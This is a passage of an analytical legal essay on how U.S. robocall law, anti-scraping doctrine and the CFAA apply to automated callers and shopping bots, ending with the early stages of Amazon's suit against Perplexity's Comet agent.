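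There is much less measured evidence on AI. The working paper *Data as liability* uses about 84,000 annual filings by American listed companies from 1994 to 2023. Attention to the risk of data breaches was about 5% higher in filings by companies that adopted AI than in the average filing. But companies could have told investors more about breaches without protecting their data any better.

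## Telephone dialing machines and the meaning of "autodialer"

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) makes callers liable for at least $500 for each unlawful call, even if the person who answered lost only a few seconds. A medical device maker's liability, by contrast, grows with the number of people its products injure.

Congress passed the act to restrain telemarketing machines. Except in an emergency, a caller needs the recipient's consent before calling a cell phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system," which lawyers usually call an autodialer, or with "an artificial or prerecorded voice." On ordinary home lines, only the voice restriction applies. For years companies worked hardest at avoiding the autodialer restriction, some by paying workers to press a button before each call. The voice restriction matters more to AI agents that speak on the phone.

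### What a million calls can cost

A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or more if the caller knowingly broke the law, according to a Second Circuit opinion published by FindLaw. Courthouse News reports a maximum of $1,500 per violation, or three times the actual loss. Few people would hire a lawyer over $500, but a class action can combine the claims of everyone a company called.

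A campaign of one million calls without consent therefore exposes a company to $500 million in damages, or $1.5 billion if it acted knowingly. Good records reduce the risk but don't remove it. If the company had consent for 99% of the calls, the other 10,000 would still cost between $5 million and $15 million. As with any statutory damages, the amount would be the same if the calls were less annoying.

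### Two verbs and a comma

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (2011) defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and to dial those numbers.

A random generator makes up telephone numbers, while a sequential one produces them in order, such as 555-0100 and then 555-0101. Either lets a telemarketer call people without knowing their numbers. Lenders, debt collectors and shops already have their customers' numbers, so they store them in a list and use software to dial them. Whether that software is an autodialer depends on the grammar of the statutory definition. If the words about a generator apply only to "produce," any machine that stores a list and dials it is covered. If they also apply to "store," a machine without a generator is not covered.

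The word "capacity" caused a second dispute, because software can often do more after an update. *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (Bumb, 2018), a federal trial court decision from New Jersey, recounts how the FCC, which writes the rules under this act, dealt with both problems. From 2003 the FCC focused on whether equipment could dial without human intervention. In 2015 it added that capacity includes whatever the equipment could do after modifications such as a software change.

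In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 2015 ruling. Anyone can install new software on a smartphone, so the FCC's reading seemed to make every smartphone an autodialer, a result the court called "utterly unreasonable."

Other appeals courts then disagreed over how to interpret the definition. The Third Circuit asked whether a device could already generate random or sequential numbers and dial them. The Ninth Circuit took a much broader view in *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* (2018), a case about a gym's promotional text messages. It held that a system that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer, "even if the system must be turned on or triggered by a person," as quoted in the National Law Review's *LiveVox HCI Not an ATDS Under Marks v. Crunch*.

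The Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Facebook texts users when someone logs in to their account from a new device. Noah Duguid, who had never had an account, kept receiving these texts and could not make them stop. Facebook had apparently stored his number because a previous owner had used it. Duguid argued that a system that stores numbers and texts them automatically is an autodialer. The Department of Justice (2020) sided with Facebook and told the Court that the definition requires a number generator.

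All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sotomayor's opinion relied first on grammar. A phrase that follows a short list of verbs normally applies to all of them, and the comma before "using" supported that reading. The opinion then considered the problems that had worried Congress. Machines that dial at random can reach emergency lines, and machines that dial in sequence can tie up every line in a hospital or business. Duguid's reading would have gone far beyond those problems and covered almost every modern cell phone.

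Duguid objected that number generators were becoming obsolete and that the narrow reading would leave the act with little effect. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the statute to fit modern technology. Shanor also describes such generators as becoming obsolete in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*.

| Reading | Makes up numbers and dials them | Dials a stored list | Worker clicks for each call | Ordinary smartphone |
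|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2015 | Covered | Covered | Not covered, according to trial courts | Apparently covered |
| Third Circuit, 2018 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| *Marks*, 2018 | Covered | Covered | Not covered, according to a trial court | Probably covered |
| *Duguid*, 2021 | Covered | Not covered without a number generator | Not covered | Not covered |

The Victorian telegraph acts covered messages sent by any electric signal, so Mr Justice Stephen could apply them to the telephone. In 1991 Congress instead defined an autodialer by a particular mechanism. Once companies stopped using that mechanism, they could dial millions of stored numbers automatically without meeting the definition.

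### A worker to press the button

Companies could not know in 2015 that they would win this argument six years later, so many bought click-to-dial systems, which stayed outside the definition of "autodialer" by having a person click to place each call. The best known is Human Call Initiator, from the call-center software company LiveVox.

According to the *Collins* opinion, National Student Loan Program, a non-profit loan guarantor, sorted telephone numbers into cell phones and landlines. It loaded the cell phone numbers into Human Call Initiator, which showed them to a worker known as a clicker. The software could not dial a number until the clicker clicked on a box. If someone answered, the clicker passed the call to another worker, the closer, who spoke with the person. Landline numbers went to a different LiveVox product, which ran on a separate server and dialed with less human help.

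This arrangement had a clear legal purpose. Calls to a borrower's home phone and cell phone were about the same overdue loan, but only the cell phone calls needed a clicker, because the autodialer restriction did not apply to ordinary home lines. In another case, *Ammons v. Diversified Adjustment Service* (2019), the court record described the system as "purposefully designed to require a human component to initiate each call," according to the trade publication insideARM.

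The clicker made no real decision. Maurice Collins, the borrower who sued, pointed out that the screen had no button for skipping or declining a number, so the clicker just worked up the list. Judge Bumb conceded that the human involvement "may seem minimal" but ruled against Collins. Every court to consider the system had held that requiring a click was enough to keep it from being an autodialer.

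Sessions' *LiveVox HCI Is Still Not an Autodialer So Stop Asking* counted at least nine rulings by the end of 2018 that LiveVox HCI was not an autodialer, and none that it was. Some courts reached that result while the FCC's broad reading of "capacity" was still in force. One plaintiff argued that programmers could rewrite the software to remove the clickers. According to Manatt's *Defendant’s Calling System Ruled Not an Autodialer*, a Florida judge called that a "pointless endeavor" and said it did not give the existing system the capacity to be an autodialer.

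*Marks* looked more threatening because it covered systems that a person merely "triggered." In *Ammons*, however, a trial court bound by *Marks* distinguished starting a machine that then makes many calls from starting each call separately. This distinction follows the language of *Marks* but makes little difference to the person called.

The court victories also helped LiveVox. After the fourth win in four cases, its general counsel told insideARM that the results were "very strong validation" of the system.

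Having a person click to start each call was probably cheap. If a clicker earned $18 an hour and started a call every six seconds, each click would cost three cents, and a million calls would cost $30,000. These figures are invented, and they leave out the software and any time the closers spend waiting. But with $500 million at stake, a company would pay $30,000 to lower its chance of liability by just about one in 17,000, and few safety features could offer a comparable return.

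### Whether people received fewer calls

National Student Loan Program called Collins 206 times between January and October 2015. He asked it to stop at least once, but the calls continued until it transferred his loan. The guarantor owed nothing under the act because a worker had clicked to place the calls. If an unlawful autodialer had made them, the guarantor would have owed at least $103,000, at $500 a call.

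In *Schlussberg v. Receivables Performance Management, LLC* (2017), a debt collector called a man's cell phone 92 times about a debt that another Verizon customer owed. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled for the collector, again because of the clicks.

These cases show that callers can place many unwanted calls even when each one requires a click. They don't show whether click-to-dial reduced the total, because people who received few calls had little reason to sue. A cost of three cents would discourage some calls that are very unlikely to succeed, such as cold calls to strangers, but it would hardly affect a company trying to collect a debt of several thousand dollars. The evidence suggests that click-to-dial mainly changed the legal status of the calls.

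A worker could have prevented some of these calls if the screen had shown how often the company had already called, whether the recipient had asked it to stop and whether the number was known to be wrong, and if the worker had been able to skip the call. But those changes would have taken time and given the company no further protection from an autodialer claim, because the courts asked only whether a person had started the call.

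The same problem can arise when an AI agent asks its user to confirm each purchase. If a court asks only whether someone clicked, the designer has no reason to show clearly what the agent is about to buy or to make refusing easy.

*Duguid* removed much of the need for clickers under the federal autodialer rule, but they did not disappear at once. In January 2026 a California court ruled for Portfolio Recovery Associates, a debt buyer that had used LiveVox's click-to-dial system. Troutman cautions in *NICE WIN!* that the plaintiff had no lawyer and no expert to examine the system.

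### Why an AI voice needs consent

After *Duguid*, an AI agent that calls a list of customers is not an autodialer unless it also generates random or sequential numbers. But the agent does not speak with a human voice, and the Supreme Court noted, in a passage quoted by the Constitutional Law Reporter, that its decision did not affect the separate restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices.

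The act does not define "artificial." In November 2023 the FCC began asking how the act applied to AI. Two months later, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In February 2024 the agency confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC, 2024) that the restriction covers current AI technologies that generate human voices, reasoning that such voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them." No one who commented on the question had disagreed.

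The FCC's rules for AI voice calls apply even when the voice is lifelike and converses as well as a person. A company must have consent before making such a call, and for telemarketing the consent must be in writing. The voice must say at the start who is responsible for the call, and a call that advertises something must also offer a way to stop further calls.

The restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices applies even when a worker controls the recordings. In 2020 the FCC ruled that calls made with "soundboard" systems, in which a worker listens to the conversation and chooses which recorded reply to play, still use a prerecorded voice. By contrast, a worker who clicks through numbers without being able to skip any takes a call outside the autodialer definition. In May 2026 a trial court called the presence of an autodialer "immaterial" to a claim about an artificial or prerecorded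 voice on a home line, the National Law Review reports. The defendant had cited *Collins*, according to TCPAWorld (2026), a blog by lawyers who defend such suits.

The voice rule gives companies a better incentive than the autodialer definition did. The obvious way to comply is to ask people whether they want the calls, which should reduce unwanted ones. But consent can become a formality if a company puts it in the small print of a web form. The rule also covers some AI calls that, as the FCC acknowledged, are neither deceptive nor annoying. A courteous reminder in an AI voice needs consent, while a human worker can read the same script to the same list without it. That favors call centers with human staff over companies that sell AI callers, regardless of which treats people better.

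### A ruling that judges need not follow

In June 2025 the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's ruling without discussing AI. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* concerned unwanted faxes, which the TCPA also restricts. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025), seven federal appeals courts had required trial judges to accept the FCC's interpretations of the act. The Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3. Trial courts must interpret the law themselves, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect," according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

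A company can now argue in court that its AI voice is outside the act. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) says a company could plausibly argue that speech composed during a conversation is not "prerecorded." But the act covers a voice that is artificial *or* prerecorded, and according to the post, there is no viable argument that an AI voice is not artificial. The post relies partly on the name "artificial intelligence," which is a weak reason because a marketing term chosen by engineers does not determine what Congress meant in 1991. The FCC's point that nobody is speaking is stronger. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit also described an artificial voice as including one that AI originates, but that case was about text messages and the decision did not depend on this description.

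A company's best reply would probably appeal to the statute's purpose. Telemarketing machines in 1991 played a message and could not respond, while an AI agent can answer questions and take a request to stop calling. But Congress found that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message." After *Duguid*, a company that benefited from the literal wording of the autodialer definition also cannot easily ask a judge to look past the literal meaning of "artificial."

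Judges have used their new freedom in disputes over text messages. Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims* explains that trial courts disagree about whether a text is a "telephone call" under the part of the act that lets people sue over violations of the do-not-call rules. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that it is not, according to Orrick's *Seventh Circuit holds texts are not ‘telephone calls’* (2026). In the states that court covers, an AI agent that texts a stored list now faces much less risk from private suits under the act than one that makes voice calls. Some companies may therefore switch from calls to texts, which might not reduce the number of unwanted messages.

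The Ninth Circuit may have opened another route in January 2026. *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) reports that the court held in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that the restriction on voices applies only when a call begins with a prerecorded message. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a similar ruling, made a few months earlier by a trial court in Illinois, about a recording that played after a live worker had opened the call. A company might now have a worker say hello and then hand the conversation to an AI voice. Neither case involved such a design, so a court might reject it. If courts accept it, the human greeter will keep these calls outside the voice restriction, just as the human clicker kept dialing systems outside the autodialer definition.

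The FCC can also change the rules itself. In August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let political organizations call cell phones with artificial or prerecorded voices without consent. The group said this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Consumer groups feared a surge of misleading calls just before the November elections. When the comment period closed in October, the agency said it had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

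### Lawsuits over AI calls and what vendors tell their customers

Most of the early suits target the businesses that wanted the calls, not the companies that made the AI:

| Defendant | Filed | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Altrua Ministries, a healthcare marketer | 2025 | At least five AI-voice messages to one man's cell phone |
| Mortgage One Funding, a Michigan lender | February 2026 | Cold calls in a synthetic or prerecorded voice about refinancing |
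| Three affiliated law firms | 2026 | AI-generated calls to find clients for mass injury suits |
| Allstate, in two suits | November 2026 | Insurance sales calls in artificial or prerecorded voices |

The plaintiffs in all of these suits say they had not consented to the calls. The details come from Mondaq's *Let's Be Real AI TCPA Lawsuits Are on the Rise*, Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026), Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* and Levine's *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (2026). These are allegations, and a company may turn out to have had consent or used human callers. The Mortgage One and Allstate complaints also cover calls by outside firms, so hiring a telemarketer may not protect a business from a suit. If a voice agent records or analyzes the conversation, the company may face separate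 claims under wiretap laws.

Vendors have responded with compliance advice. Retell AI, which sells voice agents, tells customers that the legal status of a voice depends on how a company produces it, not how human it sounds. Its guide, *The 2026 TCPA Compliance Playbook for Voice AI Outbound* (Retell AI), warns that compliance arrangements from mid-2025 are probably out of date somewhere. The guide overstates how certain the law is after *McLaughlin* when it calls the status of AI voices "settled" by the FCC, though the mistake encourages caution.

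To follow the FCC's rules, a voice agent has to check a consent record before it dials, name the responsible business at the start of the call and act on a request to stop. Unlike a click, these features can spare people unwanted calls and help them recognize who is calling, which makes them safer designs if they work as intended. But a vendor's guide is weak evidence of what its customers do, and it does not show whether unwanted calls have fallen.

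Consent records may also favor established companies. A bank or insurer can ask for permission when a customer opens an account, while a new company has to find people who will agree to hear from it. A company that makes millions of calls can also more easily afford to keep the records.

One plaintiff has tried to hold the developer of the underlying AI model responsible. In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, a Virginia man sued OpenAI and Twilio, which supplies telephone numbers, over marketing texts from a company called Fresh Start Group. He wants to represent everyone on the do-not-call list who received marketing messages generated on OpenAI's platform without having consented to receive them. TCPAWorld's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025) estimates theoretical damages at more than a trillion dollars. That figure assumes about two million unlawful messages a day for four years, based on the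 author's experience of the industry. The suit faces "massive hurdles," according to the post.

As in the DuPont cases, the plaintiff is suing a supplier over what a customer did with its product. OpenAI may not know whether a customer has consent for a particular message, but it could require customers to certify that they do and cut off those who draw many complaints. According to TCPAWorld, the suit could lead OpenAI to impose "swift and cruel" changes on businesses that use its models for outreach, including those that contact only people who have consented.

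## Shopping bots and scrapers before AI agents

The telephone rules protect people from machines that call them uninvited. Website owners have asked courts for similar protection from software that visits their pages, even when a customer has sent it. These disputes began in the 1990s over programs that compared prices, collected auction listings or bought tickets. Many were scrapers, like the programs that copied bank data.

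### The first price-comparison bots

Andersen Consulting built the first internet shopping bot, BargainFinder, in 1995. A user named a music CD, and the program checked its price at several online stores and listed the results. According to *The Impact of Shopbots on Electronic Markets* (Smith, 2002), a review of the early research, most of the stores quickly blocked it, some because they did not want to compete on price.

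Other bots soon followed, including mySimon. In an example from the Los Angeles Times (1999), a Pokémon game cost $29.99 at Toys R Us, and mySimon found 11 other stores that sold it.

Such comparisons could save people money. Smith describes a study in which the economists Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee found that comparison sites lowered the price of term life insurance by 8% to 15% between 1995 and 1997. They found no such fall for whole life insurance, which the sites did not cover.

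### eBay and the fear of imitators

Bidder's Edge let people search more than 100 auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. In 1999 eBay let Bidder's Edge collect listings for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a license, but they could not agree on how Bidder's Edge's software should search the site. eBay wanted it to send a query only when a user searched, which would have reduced the load on eBay's servers and kept the results accurate. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings into its own database so it could answer faster and alert users to new items.

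Bidder's Edge stopped when eBay asked it to, but started again after learning that its competitors still listed eBay's auctions. eBay then blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through other organizations' computers, and eBay sued.

eBay won with a claim of trespass to chattels, an old civil claim for interfering with another person's movable property. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Ronald Whyte, of a federal trial court in California, had to decide whether the software had harmed eBay's servers. It sent about 100,000 requests a day, up to 1.53% of the total by eBay's count. eBay could not point to any breakdown or extra cost that the requests had caused. It compared them to an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's store. Whyte replied that the robots would make up fewer than two in every hundred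 customers, and that nobody else in the store would see them.

The judge granted a preliminary injunction anyway, mainly because he expected other sites to copy Bidder's Edge. Ten such sites would have sent requests equal to about 15% of eBay's traffic, and with enough of these sites, eBay could have slowed down or become unavailable to its customers.

The order went further than this danger required. It barred Bidder's Edge from using an automated program to copy any part of the auction database without eBay's written permission, however few requests the program sent. A daily limit on requests would also have dealt with the load, although someone would have had to divide it among competing sites. Instead, the order gave a veto to eBay, which already licensed a few sites that accepted its terms. Whyte declined to consider whether eBay was breaking antitrust law.

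Bidder's Edge closed in early 2001 and settled before an appeals court could rule. It had expected to lose a third of its users without eBay's listings. But the market for internet companies had also collapsed by then, so the injunction may not have been the main reason it closed.

### When a harmless message is not a trespass

The California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Over 21 months, Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticizing the company to thousands of its employees. Intel's computers worked normally. The company complained about distracted employees and the time its staff had spent trying to block the messages.

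The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. It held that an electronic message is not a trespass unless it damages the computer, impairs it or causes a measurable loss of use. The time spent on blocking did not count as an injury, because a company cannot create an injury by trying to prevent one. The majority accepted that a threat of imitators could justify an injunction, as in the eBay case, but rejected Whyte's broader suggestion that using any of a server's capacity without permission is enough for trespass.

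Law professor Richard Epstein had urged the court to treat a server like land, which an owner can close to anyone without proving harm. He expected most companies to leave their servers open because they benefit from visitors, and to negotiate licenses in the remaining cases. Mark Lemley, also a law professor, warned that under this rule hundreds of millions of internet users would need permission in advance. The majority doubted that Epstein's rule would be wise. eBay and Bidder's Edge had twice tried and failed to negotiate such a license.

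After *Hamidi*, a bot that sends few requests has a good defense against a trespass claim in California. This gives engineers a legal reason to limit the load their bots put on other people's servers, the harm that worried Whyte.

### Software that buys tickets

RMG Technologies sold software that helped ticket resellers buy seats before other customers could. One buyer who used RMG's internet addresses made more than 600,000 requests to Ticketmaster in a single day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. Unlike a price-comparison bot, this software directly harmed other shoppers, because fans who couldn't get tickets from Ticketmaster had to pay a reseller's price or miss the concert.

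RMG argued that its product was "simply a type of internet browser." The court granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction in 2007. Goldman explains and criticizes the court's reasons in *Ticketmaster Wins Big Injunction in Hannah Montana Case*. The court enforced the site's terms of use as a contract. Those terms forbade commercial use and were written to bind anyone who continued past the home page. The court also held that RMG infringed copyright by loading Ticketmaster's pages in violation of the terms. It held that selling the software broke a law against defeating copyright protections, because the software got past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from machines. Only the CFAA claim failed, because Ticketmaster had not shown the $5,000 in losses that the act required.

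None of these grounds depended on the harm to fans. A price-comparison site that loaded the same pages for profit could have broken the same terms and infringed the same copyright. Goldman also pointed out that Ticketmaster needed the law because it had not designed a sale that could resist such software. In 2016 Congress passed a narrower law, the BOTS Act, which forbids getting around ticket sites' security measures and purchase limits. It covers the practice that hurts fans without affecting price comparison.

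### Whose permission counts under the CFAA

Website owners could also use the CFAA, which Ohm calls the most important federal law against hacking, viruses and ransomware in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. Its wording is broad enough that it may also cover ordinary web software.

In 2008 a start-up called Power Ventures offered an app that let people manage all their social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent invitations to their friends. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses to continue.

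In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the company had violated the CFAA by continuing after Facebook's letter. Until then, it could reasonably have thought that its users' permission was enough. Breaking Facebook's terms of service would not have violated the act by itself, but a direct refusal overrode the users' consent. (The same court distinguished this ruling ten years later in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.)

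The judges compared Facebook to a bank that turns away a visitor carrying a shotgun, even though a customer has given him the key to her safe deposit box. But the rule did not require Facebook to show that Power Ventures was dangerous, as the armed visitor obviously is, so a platform could refuse a harmless tool in the same way. Facebook also passed the $5,000 threshold by counting the time its staff spent investigating and responding, a kind of expense that had not counted as harm in *Hamidi*.

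Website owners still had to word their refusals carefully. According to the law firm Proskauer, a trial court dismissed Ticketmaster's CFAA claim against a ticket broker in 2018 because Ticketmaster's letter had not clearly revoked the broker's access, a problem a company can fix by writing a better letter.

The Supreme Court took a different approach to authorization in *Van Buren* (2021), the case of the police officer who searched a database for a forbidden purpose. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular area of it. The Court left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or whether a contract or policy is enough.

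hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. In 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter ordering it to stop. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction that required LinkedIn to let it continue. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019, and did so again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. The court reasoned that anyone with a browser can read a public web page, so LinkedIn's letter probably did not make hiQ's access unauthorized.

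hiQ still lost in the end. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which banned scraping, and its contractors had created fake accounts. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached the agreement. The next month hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against scraping LinkedIn. LinkedIn's letter had already hurt the company five years earlier, when, according to hiQ's chief executive, a round of funding stalled and several employees left.

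By the end of 2022, a company building a bot could lower its legal risk in several ways:

| Legal claim | What the website owner needs to show | How a bot can lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels, after *Hamidi* | Damage, impairment or a measurable loss of use | Send fewer requests |
| CFAA, after *Power Ventures* | Continued use of password-protected pages after a clear refusal | Leave when told to |
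| CFAA, after *hiQ* | A barrier such as a login; a public page probably has none | Read only public pages |
| Breach of contract | An agreement to the site's terms, and a breach | Avoid creating an account |

The last two methods keep bots out of customers' accounts. This is safer in one respect, because the bots don't need anyone's password, but they also can't check a loyalty balance, learn from past purchases or filter a social media feed.

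### Comparison sites that merchants paid for

Price comparison survived, but most of it came to depend on the stores. Early on, sellers of computer hardware were already entering their own prices on Price Watch and paying to appear there, according to a 1990s column by Cybertalk. Other bots earned commissions of 3% to 5% on the sales they referred. In late 2000 and early 2001, most also began letting stores pay for a better position in the results. These fees soon brought in about 40% of a typical bot's revenue, according to Smith. RetailWire's *Shopper Sites Beyond Compare* later reported that Shopping.com, the largest comparison site, expected about $70 million in commissions on $1 billion of sales, or 7%.

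Large companies bought other bots. Amazon paid $180 million for Junglee, a comparison site, in 1998 and relaunched its technology a year later as a search tool. *Bot Till You Drop* (Taylor, 1999) reports that a search for Tom Clancy books on the tool no longer showed prices at Barnes & Noble or Borders.

Stores also offered licensed data feeds, which let software read prices directly. A feed is cheaper and faster than scraping, but the store can withdraw it. The start-up PriceZombie used Amazon's feed to tell shoppers whether a price might soon fall. Van Loo (2026) recounts in *Consumer Agents* that Amazon cut PriceZombie off after realizing that it showed past prices. PriceZombie reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days, and it shut down soon afterwards.

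The eBay injunction probably did not cause the move to paid positions, which began a few months later. Price Watch had charged stores before the ruling, and Amazon had already bought Junglee. In 1999 mySimon's chief executive said a bot was unlikely to succeed if stores thought it was "out to destroy their brand." Shoppers were not paying for the service, so the money had to come from stores or advertisers, and advertising was becoming harder to sell.

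A comparison site would have had a reason to protect stores' profits even with an unlimited right to scrape. In an economic model that Smith describes, the site earns most when prices continue to differ and some stores stay off it. If every store matched the lowest price, nobody would need to compare. Sites also had an engineering reason to cooperate with stores, because a bot that queried stores one by one typically took 45 seconds to show results, while a site that already had the stores' prices could answer much faster.

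The law mattered more when a website wanted to keep a tool out but could not block it alone. eBay's blocks failed against Bidder's Edge, and Facebook's failed against Power Ventures, so both companies needed a court. The stores that blocked BargainFinder did not need one, and neither did Amazon when it cut off PriceZombie. But legal risk may have made a start-up like PriceZombie more willing to rely on a feed. On this evidence, advertising economics explains most of what happened to ordinary price comparison, while the law had more effect on tools for auctions and social media.

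### Would better law produce better shopping assistants?

Van Loo gives the law a larger role, arguing that established companies have used the CFAA, contracts, trademarks and trespass claims for decades to stop software that would save customers money or give them more control. Kadri (2021), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, similarly argues that courts let platforms control access to websites much as landowners control access to land. *Hacking Antitrust: Competition Policy and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) describes the CFAA as an unexpected way around competition policy.

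A legal threat can deter a developer even without a lawsuit. Louis Barclay made a tool called Unfollow Everything, which emptied a person's Facebook feed with one click so they could choose again whom to follow. Facebook sent him a letter claiming that he had violated its terms and its trademark. Barclay concluded that it was "completely irrelevant that you're right and they're wrong," because fighting a large technology company would put his finances, mental health and years of his life at risk.

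These cases show how a legal threat can stop a product, but Van Loo acknowledges that nobody has measured how many start-ups such threats affected. Some of the examples involved no lawsuit. AutoSlash rebooked rental cars when prices fell, until the big rental companies denied it access. A narrower CFAA would not have prevented this, so Van Loo also supports laws that require companies to share data with tools their customers choose, as Congress tried to do for bank accounts.

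The platforms have serious arguments. Bots use server capacity, and enough of them could slow a site for everyone. A tool that stores passwords carries the same risk of theft as a bank-data aggregator that stores them. The privacy objection is even harder to answer, because a Facebook user can agree to share her own information but can't give consent for the friends whose posts she sees.

Van Loo suspects that many of these concerns are pretexts, because the same companies give other businesses wide access while blocking tools that might send customers elsewhere. The *hiQ* case offers some support. LinkedIn argued that it was protecting members who did not want their employers to know they had updated their profiles, but the Ninth Circuit noted that LinkedIn's own product for recruiters alerted them to such changes.

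A platform's approval does not guarantee privacy either. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users from the maker of an app that had collected it through Facebook's official interface. Limits on requests, access tokens in place of passwords, and restrictions on what data a tool may keep would reduce these risks more directly than a platform veto. They would also be fairer if the platform applied them to its own products and partners.

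Opening websites to shopping assistants would bring other problems. A popular assistant can become powerful itself. Travel search sites have charged commissions of 15% or more, and one study estimated that American Airlines lost $35 million to $40 million in the three months after two of them dropped its flights in a dispute over fees. Van Loo's *Digital Market Perfection* also warns that assistants able to move millions of customers at once could make some markets unstable.

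An assistant may also be disloyal to the shopper. A recent lawsuit alleges that Honey, a browser tool that promised to find discount codes, applied worse ones because it received payment for them. Van Loo suggests holding some assistants to a stricter duty to serve their users, like the one many states now impose on mortgage brokers. Trespass law and the CFAA contain no such duty, so a judge applying them can decide whether an assistant may use a website, but not whether it must find the shopper the best price.

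## Amazon v. Perplexity: does a shopping agent "access" a website?

In 2025 Perplexity, an AI start-up, released Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide how the CFAA applies to an AI agent. It ruled for Perplexity because, on the evidence so far, the person using Comet "accesses" Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not. The same court had focused in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* on whether the website had given permission, but here it focused on who had accessed the computers, which depended on how data travels between Amazon, Perplexity and the shopper.

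### How Comet's agent shops

Like an ordinary browser, Comet runs on the user's own computer, requests pages from websites, displays them and sends back what the user types or clicks. Its AI agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, is optional. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, which draws on Perplexity's appeal brief, the user turns it on by clicking a tab in the upper right corner of the window.

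Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for a kettle under $40:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it, just as it would for a person shopping alone.
2. The Assistant sends Perplexity's servers an encrypted screenshot of the page, or a copy of its HTML, the code that describes its contents.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as typing "kettle" into the search box.
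4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends the search to Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the Assistant has found or bought the kettle. Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers each exchange data only with the user's computer, and Perplexity built its defense on this fact. Amazon built its case on the role of Perplexity's servers, which send the Assistant the instructions it needs to navigate the site and receive pictures of the user's account.

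Perplexity says that login details stay on users' computers and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). A screenshot of an Amazon account can still show a home address or a list of past orders.

### From a warning to a lawsuit

The companies had clashed before Comet existed. Amazon alleges in its complaint, according to Retail Insight Network, that in November 2024 a Perplexity tool called Buy with Pro placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. That design would have been harder to defend in 2026, because Perplexity could not easily have argued that someone else was using accounts it managed.

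Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, but in August 2025 it found Comet's agent there. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, which made the agent look like a person shopping in Chrome.

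Amazon (2025) described the next few days in a letter that October. Amazon wrote that it asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon then installed a technical block. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a new version of Comet designed to get around the block.

The two sides still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to avoid detection. Its resemblance to Chrome's string is weak evidence of intent, because many browsers use Chrome's open-source code and send a similar string so that websites display properly. The timing of the update is stronger evidence, if Amazon's account is correct.

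Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and immediately asked for a preliminary injunction. The suit was its first against an AI company over a shopping agent.

### An injunction that never took effect

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, said at a hearing in March 2026 that the question was close, and on March 9 she granted the injunction in a short order. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and sending account information to its own servers. As in *Power Ventures*, the user's consent could not replace the website's.

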